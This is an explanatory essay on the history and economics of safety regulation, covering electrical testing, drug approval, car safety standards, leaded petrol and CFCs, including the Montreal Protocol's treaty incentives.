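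In 1894 he opened a laboratory in Chicago with two employees, $350 of equipment and support from two insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Some equipment makers also backed the laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its mark gave buyers safety information they could not get by looking at a lamp. This is Akerlof's licensing remedy applied to an object. By 2016 UL was conducting close to 100,000 product investigations a year.

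Government again came later and relied on the private system. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the American workplace safety agency requires a recognised testing laboratory to approve many kinds of electrical equipment used at work, but the agency leaves the testing to the laboratories. It's hard to say how many fires UL prevented, because wiring rules and materials improved over the same period. The insurers' incentive to prevent fires is easier to judge, because bad wiring can burn down a house in one night and the insurer has to pay for it.

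### Testing medicines before sale

Insurers did not do the same for medicines. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal law didn't forbid selling an untested poison as medicine. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

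Investigators traced these sudden deaths to one firm within weeks. Concern for its brand or the threat of lawsuits might have made Massengill more careful afterwards, but the firm hadn't known about the danger beforehand, so it had no known danger to hide or guarantee against. In 1938 Congress required makers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

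The harm from thalidomide was much harder to detect. A West German company launched the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The harm appeared months later, in the baby, and doctors took about four years to identify the cause. By then the drug had harmed around 10,000 children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. She did this under the 1938 law, so the existing rules had already prevented most of the American harm before Congress tightened them in response in 1962.

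The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required makers to show in controlled trials that a drug worked. The trial requirement had little to do with thalidomide, but it provided information that experience alone doesn't. Most people with a sore throat get better whatever they take, so customers can stay satisfied with a useless pill for decades.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the amendments did patients more harm than good. American companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman predicted from earlier data that the old rate would have continued, and used the demand for new drugs to estimate what patients lost. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them and their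 sales would have dropped after launch. He saw little sign of this and concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs. Overall, he estimated, the amendments cost patients the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

His measure of waste is the weakest part of this because it assumes that doctors find out which drugs work, which the supporters of controlled trials doubted. The amendments also made the FDA review drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some of these were found ineffective only because their makers lacked good trials. But even if half of them worked, doctors had been prescribing hundreds of products that didn't, some of them for decades.

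Other critics questioned how much of the fall in new drugs the law had caused. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes account for the remaining threefold decline. Defenders of the law added that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones, which Peltzman disputed.

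Peltzman was right that delay harms patients, and that officials have poor incentives to avoid it. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face a hearing in Congress, while the people who die waiting for a good one never hear of it. Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the standard of proof. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff and decide faster while still requiring the trials. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that dangerous drugs approved under the new system took away at most 56,000.

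### Standards for cars

A car buyer in 1960 could judge comfort and acceleration on a test drive, but could not tell what the steering column would do to a driver's chest in a crash. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) made car design a political issue, and Congress passed a safety law the next year. The first standards, most of which took effect at the start of 1968, required seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact, padded dashboards and stronger windscreens.

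The National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint for comparison with steamboats convert to 18.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s, 6.0 in 1957, 5.5 in 1967, 3.4 in 1977 and 2.6 in 1987. The rate fell by 8% in the decade before the federal standards and by 39% in the decade after. But it had already dropped by two thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957 without such standards, and the 1970s also brought an oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, so the law may not account for all of the later decline.

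In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) claimed that the standards had not reduced deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman suggested that drivers who felt safer drove faster or less carefully, which would save some people inside cars but kill more pedestrians. He fitted a statistical model to deaths between 1947 and 1965, using factors such as speed, alcohol, income and the share of young drivers, and projected it to 1972. Actual deaths were close to the projection, so he concluded that riskier driving had offset the benefit of the equipment.

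The idea is reasonable, but nineteen yearly figures are too few to separate the effects of that many factors reliably, and any error in the projection looks like a change in how people drove. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used more years of data and found that the standards saved many lives, though riskier driving offset some of the benefit. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) had a better natural comparison, because American states began requiring people to wear belts in different years. It found that deaths among car occupants fell as belt use rose, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car.

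The American road safety agency's own estimate is much larger. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane (2015) credited safety equipment with saving about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. This probably somewhat overstates the standards' effect, because it includes equipment that makers installed voluntarily and relies largely on how well people survive crashes, which would miss any extra crashes caused by overconfidence. A standard for new cars also couldn't make people wear seat belts. Only about one in seven Americans in front seats wore one in the early 1980s, and use rose sharply after states made it compulsory.

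### When private correction was enough

Car crashes are sudden and expensive, and insurers pay for a great many of them, so it is odd that insurers didn't force safer designs on car makers before 1966. The main reason is probably that people blamed the driver. Courts did too. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car that protected people in a collision, because colliding was not its intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Until then a maker could usually leave the cost of a dangerous steering column to the driver, the victim and their insurers. (With a driverless car, the company responsible for the driving would be much harder to overlook.)

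Boiler insurers also had an easier job than car insurers because they could inspect each boiler and charge its owner more if it was in bad condition. A car insurer would have had to persuade manufacturers in Detroit to change their designs, and if it had paid for crash tests on its own, its competitors would have benefited from the results for free.

American insurers eventually shared the cost of testing through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they had founded in 1959. In 1995, almost thirty years after Congress acted, the institute began publishing ratings from a demanding frontal crash test, so buyers could compare a quality they could not see for themselves. Manufacturers redesigned cars that scored badly. The institute later found that drivers of top-rated cars were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of the lowest-rated cars, though some of that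 gap may reflect who buys which car.

Insurers had even less evidence about the harm medicines caused. A boiler explosion leaves torn metal to examine, but when a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, the patients it harms look like any other heart patients. The harm can be detected only by comparing many people who took the drug with many who didn't, and before 1962 American law didn't require companies to do that.

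## Leaded petrol and harm to people outside the sale

Insurers inspected boilers because explosions cost them money, but lead from exhaust pipes cost oil companies, car makers and drivers' insurers nothing. Better information for buyers wouldn't have helped much either, because the harm fell on people outside the sale.

### What lead did for an engine

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses fuel and air, a spark lights the mixture, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Knock happens when part of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. Smil (2023), in *Hitting the Books*, explains that this can raise the pressure to almost 180 times that of the atmosphere, and that severe knocking can melt pistons. Engines that compress the mixture more get more work out of each gallon but knock more easily. Ford's Model T compressed the mixture only about fourfold, which limited knock but wasted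 fuel.

General Motors (GM) wanted more powerful engines. Its head of research, Charles Kettering, gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, an engineer who later introduced CFCs. In December 1921, after years of trying other chemicals, Midgley's team found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock. The dose cost about a cent, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). In today's terms, lead raised the fuel's octane number, which measures resistance to knock.

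Leaded petrol gave drivers extra power but exposed everybody near a road to lead. People breathed it in, and it settled on soil, food and house dust. Children took in the most for their size, because they breathe and eat more relative to their weight and put dusty hands in their mouths. Their brains were also still developing. At doses too low to cause obvious symptoms, lead lowers intelligence and shortens attention. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe most of this damage as permanent. Parents could not have noticed the damage or traced it to traffic.

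GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. They made the danger harder to see by keeping the word "lead" out of the additive's name and advertising.

### Was ethanol a workable substitute?

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, also stops knock, and GM knew this. Two months before the lead discovery, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. This account is from Kovarik (1994), *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, which draws on GM files that became public in 1991. According to Kovarik (2003), in *ETHYL*, adding three grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol reduced knock about as much as blending in 15% to 20% ethanol.

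In April 1925, while lead was under attack, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that no other known material would do the job. This was false. A government report printed the next month noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends.

Historians disagree about whether ethanol was a good substitute, mainly because they disagree about its cost. Smil argues that ethanol cost more than petrol, that there wasn't enough of it, and that making more would have used up crops. The crop problem looks manageable. Replacing all petrol would have taken about half of American farmland, but a 20% blend in 1920 needed only about 9% of the grain and sugar harvest. The price is less clear. Midgley quoted $2 a gallon in 1921, but that was for alcohol made from straw and other farm waste. Ford told a member of the government's expert committee in 1925 that alcohol reportedly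 cost between 10 and 20 cents.

By a rough calculation, if lead cost one cent per gallon of fuel and the rival blend was one-fifth ethanol, the ethanol could cost only five cents a gallon more than the petrol it replaced before leaded fuel became cheaper. This ignores ethanol's lower energy content, which a suitable high-compression engine could largely make up for. The British fuel expert Eugene Ormandy thought in 1919 that alcohol could not compete at the prices of the time.

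Leaded petrol faced one market test in the United States, and it was not a fair one. In the 1930s about 2,000 filling stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol. Agrol cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and the plant that made it had closed by 1939. Until 1940, when it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court, Ethyl barred wholesalers from handling its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels. The Federal Trade Commission had also declared leaded petrol entirely safe and ordered competitors to stop criticising it.

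Profit clearly mattered to GM. In March 1923 Midgley wrote to Kettering that they could count on at least a fifth of American petrol sales, at three cents gross a gallon. Americans bought around 8 billion gallons a year, so a fifth would have brought in $48 million. GM could control the supply of tetraethyl lead but not of alcohol, which anybody with a still could make.

Type Investigations (2000) makes the strongest accusation, that the companies knew of safer additives and covered them up. Older histories mostly treated lead as the only practical solution. Even the one by Rosner and Markowitz, who were highly critical of the industry, credited lead with making the modern car possible. The companies that developed leaded petrol call the newer accounts distorted, but many original records are missing from public archives, and a court sealed tens of thousands of others in 2002 at the industry's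 request.

The evidence best supports the view that ethanol worked but probably cost slightly more than lead. A company that had to pay for the harm from lead would have had good reason to accept an extra cost of a penny or so a gallon and have its chemists work on reducing it. GM didn't have to pay, so lead, which was cheaper and which GM could control, was the obvious choice. Some other substitutes were less attractive than they seemed at the time. Benzene, for example, also stopped knock but turned out to cause cancer.

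### The warnings and the one-day conference

The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM's chairman about it. Midgley, who spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning, replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data.

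GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The contract let the company approve the reports before publication, and bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their letters.

The workers who made the concentrated additive were the first to be harmed. In October 1924 five men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within days, after hallucinations and violent delirium, and more than 30 others fell ill. (One of Kovarik's figures for the deaths is seven.) Workers had already died at plants in Dayton and at Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines promptly published its finding that the danger to the public was remote, but critics pointed out that it had kept its test animals' cages well ventilated and prevented lead dust from building up.

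In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, and Ethyl suspended sales. The companies argued that the Bayway deaths showed only that the concentrated liquid was dangerous, and that two years of public use had produced no known victims. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an apparent gift of God. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson replied that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, asked how anybody could control exposure nationwide when lead poisoned workers even in carefully run factories.

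The two sides disagreed mainly about whether critics had to prove that leaded petrol was harmful or its defenders had to prove that it was safe. If critics had to prove harm, two years without obvious cases counted in its favour. But lead builds up in the body, so obvious cases would probably not have appeared that soon even if the critics were right. The conference lasted less than seven hours and hardly discussed substitutes, although the Surgeon General had planned to spend days on them.

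A committee of experts then had seven months to study 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found some signs of stored lead but no clear poisoning. One member estimated street exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik points out that this can only be temporary, because lead that builds up in an engine must eventually start coming out. The committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion and asked the government to keep investigating.

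That was a reasonable conclusion from seven months of data. The more serious failure came afterwards, when the government did not follow the advice. For about forty years, Ethyl and GM paid for all the research on the additive's effects.

### Kehoe's threshold

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, did most of that research. His first studies compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men at the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, and Kehoe concluded that its presence alone did not show poisoning. When critics objected that the second group had breathed the same factory's fumes, he looked for people far from any industry and tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City. He found lead in their bodies too, as well as in their food and on their utensils.

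Kehoe inferred that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body excreted it about as fast as it absorbed it, and that it did no harm below a certain level. He set that threshold partly by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. The threshold was 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and doctors used these limits for decades.

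The inference has two gaps. Finding lead in the farmers showed that it was common, but not that it was natural or safe. Kehoe looked for symptoms that a doctor could see in an examination, so his method could not have detected a slight loss of intelligence in a child.

### Patterson's ice and Needleman's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while working out the age of the Earth from the rate at which uranium decays into lead. Stray lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He learned to keep it out with unusually strict laboratory methods, which let him measure how much lead there had been before people spread it around. Kehoe had never measured this.

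For this he needed samples from before modern pollution. He used ancient mummies, deep-ocean fish and cores of Greenland ice, which forms in yearly layers that can be dated and tested. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues estimated that modern human bodies held about 600 times the pre-industrial level. This meant that Kehoe's Mexican farmers had also been contaminated, and that Kehoe had never compared anyone with an unexposed person.

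Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson later lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Patterson had shown that exposure was abnormal, but not that it was harmful. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and co-author of the history cited above, looked for harm in children. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but learning problems might come from lead a child had swallowed years earlier. Needleman's team therefore used milk teeth, which store lead as they grow. They collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren, measured the lead in them, and compared it with the children's intelligence test scores and behaviour at school. After allowing for family circumstances, they reported in 1979 that children with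 more lead did worse, with a loss of about five IQ points.

Losing five IQ points matters a great deal across a population, though the industry called the loss small and for one child it might be. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and another 2.3% above 130. If everyone loses five points, the share below 70 rises to 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to 1.0%.

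Families in polluted streets also tend to be poorer, and no statistical adjustment fully removes that problem. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second inquiry in 1991. Both inquiries cleared him. More importantly, other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. A combined analysis of seven long-running studies found a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and a smaller further loss between 10 and 20. If that is right, the first few micrograms do the most damage per microgram, nearly the opposite of what Kehoe believed.

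### Two reasons to take the lead out

The United States began removing lead from petrol before Needleman published his study, at first mainly to protect catalytic converters rather than children's health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM planned to comply by fitting catalytic converters, exhaust devices that use platinum to help turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM needed unleaded petrol. It could demand this without hurting one of its own businesses because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

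Most new cars from the 1975 model year onwards needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to stock it and car makers to fit fuel inlets too narrow for leaded-petrol nozzles.

The second reason was health. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of all their petrol, which would protect people from the exhaust of older cars. Ethyl and DuPont sued. They won in 1974 but lost in 1976, when the full appeals court ruled that the law allowed the agency to act before it had proof of actual harm.

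Catalytic converters probably reduced lead use more than limits on refineries did. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) cites an estimate that the limits produced about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, while the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that had converters. But without the limits, lead use would not have fallen to its 1981 level until around 1987. Neither part of the decline happened by default, because car makers fitted converters to comply with a law.

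Europe acted against leaded petrol only after two separate demands coincided in 1983. British campaigners wanted lead out of petrol to protect children, while Germans wanted cars fitted with catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol, because air pollution was killing their forests. A European directive followed two years later. Nigel Haigh, whose account appears in Needleman and Gee, asks what would have happened if somebody had invented a converter that tolerated lead. The EPA's medical staff had worried about the same possibility, so they insisted on a separate health rule.

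The lead industry was not going to solve the problem itself. Over dinner, Needleman asked a DuPont representative why such a capable company had not developed a safer additive. The man said that DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the $100 million in research would not pay for itself. This is the recollection of one of DuPont's opponents, but the reasoning makes commercial sense.

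### Trading the right to use lead

In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the limits on lead, but a year later it tightened them. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, attributes the reversal partly to public opinion and partly to the refiners. Large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead, and they did not want competitors to avoid the expense. Small refiners could not afford the equipment. A system of tradable credits gave both groups part of what they wanted.

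Earlier limits had applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. The 1982 rules set a limit of 1.10 grams for each gallon of leaded petrol, and refiners could meet it jointly. In effect, each had to satisfy:

lead used + credits sold − credits bought ≤ limit × gallons of leaded petrol

Suppose the limit is 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, and a large refinery makes 10 million gallons at 0.80 grams. It is 3 million grams under its limit and can sell that amount as credits. A small refinery with old equipment makes 10 million gallons at 1.40 grams and buys them. Together they average 1.10 grams, just as if both had complied separately, but the refinery that can cut lead more cheaply makes the reduction. Credits cost less than a cent per gram at first, so the small refinery would have paid under $30,000.

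The lead limit fell to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. To soften the drop, the EPA let refiners bank credits by cutting lead early in 1985 and use them until the end of 1987. They banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had predicted. Banking didn't change the total lead allowed, but it brought some of the reduction forward.

Traded credits amounted to about 7% of the lead used in late 1983 and more than half by mid-1987. The EPA had expected banking alone to save up to $226 million, or about a fifth of the cost of the new limit. Newell and Rogers put the savings from the whole system, compared with a uniform limit, at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is rough because the EPA never collected full price data, but refiners are unlikely to have traded so much unless it saved them money.

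The system also had a loophole. Because the limit applied per gallon, anyone who added alcohol to leaded petrol lowered its average lead content and earned credits to sell. By 1986 about 600 alcohol blenders, many of them large service stations, were sending the EPA reports full of errors, and some sellers of invalid credits disappeared before the agency caught them. Still, the blenders were a cheap source of octane, and a small price on lead was enough to make alcohol worth adding sixty years after GM had dismissed it.

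### What the reduction was worth

The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. The share of young children above 10 micrograms fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 4% in the early 1990s. Food companies stopped using lead solder in cans over the same period, so the removal of lead from petrol does not explain the whole decline.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's analysis of the 0.10 gram limit, found that blood lead fell as leaded petrol use declined over the years, and rose every summer, when people drove more. In separate experiments, researchers changed the isotopes of the lead in petrol so that they could recognise it in people's blood.

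The EPA estimated the cost of the new limit by running a computer model of American refineries under the old and new limits and taking the difference in cost. These are its figures for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Treatment and extra teaching for children | 600 |
| Less engine and exhaust maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
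| Effects on adults' blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |

The benefits exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion without the blood-pressure figure and by $7.2 billion with it. Most of the blood-pressure figure comes from about 5,000 avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on the blood-pressure evidence because it was too new for other scientists to have checked. The figure for children is also cautious, because it leaves out lasting damage to their intelligence and gives no value to reducing lead in children who were already below 25 micrograms.

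These totals, scaled down to one driver, show why the market did not solve the problem. Suppose someone with an older car drives 10,000 miles a year on 500 gallons. Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents more per gallon at the pump, or $35 a year. The EPA estimated that nearly lead-free fuel would save this driver $17 in spark plugs, exhaust repairs and oil changes. Switching would therefore leave the driver $18 a year worse off.

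Spread over the same mileage, the EPA's other totals come to about $11 a year in avoided costs for children and $110 in avoided blood-pressure effects, nearly all of it benefiting other people. Unleaded petrol also cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make, or $10 a year, and retailers' pricing accounted for most of the difference at the pump. Society would therefore gain $17 + $11 − $10 = $18 a year from the switch even without the blood-pressure effects, and about $128 with them, but the driver would still choose leaded. Many drivers did so even when it damaged their cars' catalytic converters. In a 1983 survey, 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded.

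Hollingsworth and Rudik's study of deaths near NASCAR racetracks implies far greater harm. At its figure of $1,100 per gram, the roughly 500 grams in this example would do $550,000 of damage a year. That figure can't hold for all leaded petrol, because the 200,000 tonnes that American cars emitted each year at the peak would then have done $220 trillion of damage, far more than the American economy produces. Either each gram did unusual harm around racetracks or the estimate is too high. The study is better evidence that leaded exhaust killed older people, which the EPA had only tentatively suggested in 1985, than of the average damage per gram.

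### Does wealth clean up pollution by itself?

The environmental Kuznets curve is the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and then falls once it becomes rich. Some people conclude that growth will eventually reduce the pollution it causes. Rich countries generally acted on lead before poor ones, which seems to fit this idea. But if wealth were the cause, countries with similar incomes should have acted at similar times.

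Countries with similar incomes often phased out leaded petrol at different speeds. West Germany limited lead to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 in 1976, then postponed this until European law required it. Britain had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, which may explain the delay better than its income does. By 1995 unleaded petrol had more than 80% of the market in Germany, Sweden, Finland and Austria, but less than 30% in France, which was about as rich. Its share was higher where leaded fuel was taxed more heavily and more cars had catalytic converters.

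Some poor countries also acted early. Bangladesh ended sales of leaded petrol in 1999, and India and China did so in 2000, the year the European Union's general ban took effect. Australia followed in 2002. Twenty-five sub-Saharan African countries agreed on a phase-out plan with the World Bank in 2001, and almost the whole region had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2006. Algeria, an oil producer richer than most of those countries, did not stop until 2021.

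Wealth did make action easier. Rich countries could pay for the research, their drivers replaced old cars sooner, and their voters demanded cleaner air. A defender of the curve could fairly count the Clean Air Act as a result of prosperity, but on that account rich countries still needed regulation. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, whose work in the 1990s made the curve well known, thought that government policy was the strongest link between income and cleaner air, and that the improvement was not automatic. Poor countries could act at much lower incomes than America had in 1970 because others had already done the science and developed the replacement fuels.

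### The last leaded fuel

Algeria's filling stations sold their last leaded petrol in July 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme announced the end of its use in road vehicles worldwide the following month. That was almost a century after the conference in Washington. Lead from car exhaust remains in city soils.

Small aircraft still use leaded petrol. The American ban of 1996 covered only road vehicles, and lead prevents knock, which could cause a crash in the high-compression engines of many piston-engined planes. Their usual fuel is called "low lead", but it can contain about 2.1 grams per gallon, nearly as much as the average American petrol of 1973. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded replacement for piston-engined planes in 2022, and the EPA formally found in 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers public health.

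In 2026 leaded aviation fuel is still legal in the United States, and the government and industry aim to eliminate it by the end of 2030. Until then, a 2024 law requires airports that sold it in 2022 to keep selling it unless they can offer pilots a suitable unleaded fuel. Congress wanted to ensure that pilots could get safe fuel for their aircraft when they landed.

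## CFCs and harm shared by every country

Much of the lead from car exhaust settled in the country where the petrol was burned, so a government that acted alone still protected its own people. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) stay in the air for decades and spread around the world. A country that gives them up shares the benefit with everyone else and still suffers from other countries' emissions.

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, whose team had found the lead additive for petrol, worked with colleagues to produce a refrigerant from carbon, chlorine and fluorine. To show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, he inhaled it in front of the American Chemical Society in 1930 and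 breathed it out over a candle, which went out. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronic parts. For more than forty years after their invention, nobody knew of any serious harm from CFCs.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air wherever he looked, even far from any factory, but he saw no danger in such tiny amounts.

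Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. CFCs don't dissolve in rain or react with other substances in the lower atmosphere, which is also why they are safe in a kitchen. They therefore last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

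Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a more stable compound.

Molina and Rowland published this in *Nature* in 1974 and soon afterwards estimated that, at the current rate of release, the world would eventually lose 7% to 13% of its ozone. They also warned that the loss would keep growing for years after production stopped, because so much CFC would still be rising through the atmosphere. The estimates changed as chemists measured the reactions better. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. By the early 1980s a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the problem was shrinking.

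In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted a loss anywhere near as large. The October average had dropped from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to around 200 by 1984. A hundred Dobson units is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 1 mm thick at ground level, so the drop was equivalent to thinning that layer from about 3 mm to 2 mm.

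The models left out reactions that happen in very cold air. Normally, most chlorine in the stratosphere is in stable compounds that don't destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable compounds into chlorine gas, which the returning sunlight splits into single atoms in spring. These atoms destroy ozone through a faster set of reactions that doesn't need free oxygen atoms.

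The Antarctic measurements showed that ozone could collapse suddenly, but not that CFCs were responsible. Some scientists suspected changes in winds or the sun. In August and September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, two weeks before the expedition announced its results. They had a strong theory that CFCs could destroy ozone and an alarming measurement of ozone loss, but nobody had yet firmly connected the two.

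### Why each country had a reason to wait

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett analyses treaties like this one as a game between countries. An example with invented numbers shows the main idea, which is the usual problem with public goods. Ten identical countries use CFCs. Giving them up costs a country $6 billion and brings $2 billion of benefit to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten give them up, each gains 20 − 6 = $14 billion. But each country pays $6 billion for its own cut and gets back only $2 billion, so it is $4 billion better off if it keeps using CFCs, however many of the others have stopped.

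Now suppose treaty members stop trading with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and that losing a trading partner costs a country $1 billion. The table gives one country's payoff in billions of dollars.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade limits | Stay out, trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
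| 7 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

With trade limits, a country does better by staying out until six others have joined, and by joining once there are seven. The game now has two stable outcomes, nobody joining or everybody joining, so the difficulty is getting past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, with two thirds of world consumption between them, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound by it while too few others had joined.

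Trade restrictions also hurt members, so countries outside the treaty might doubt the threat to impose them. Barrett thought the threat was credible because, without restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to those countries and undone the members' cuts. The treaty's actual rules banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990, and later banned imports of refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs.

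Trade limits may not be enough to get a poorer country to join. Suppose one of the ten countries would have to pay 12 to give up CFCs because it is just starting to build refrigerator factories. If the other nine have joined, it gets 20 − 12 = 8 by joining and 9 by staying out. But each of the nine gains 3 if it joins, 2 from the ozone and 1 from renewed trade. If the nine together pay it 2, it gets 10 by joining, and all ten countries are better off than if it stayed out.

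The 1987 Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use before they had to cut it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025), but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying in developing countries. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. Skin cancer caused by ozone loss mostly affects pale-skinned people, so rich northern countries had more to gain from the deal and good reason to pay for it.

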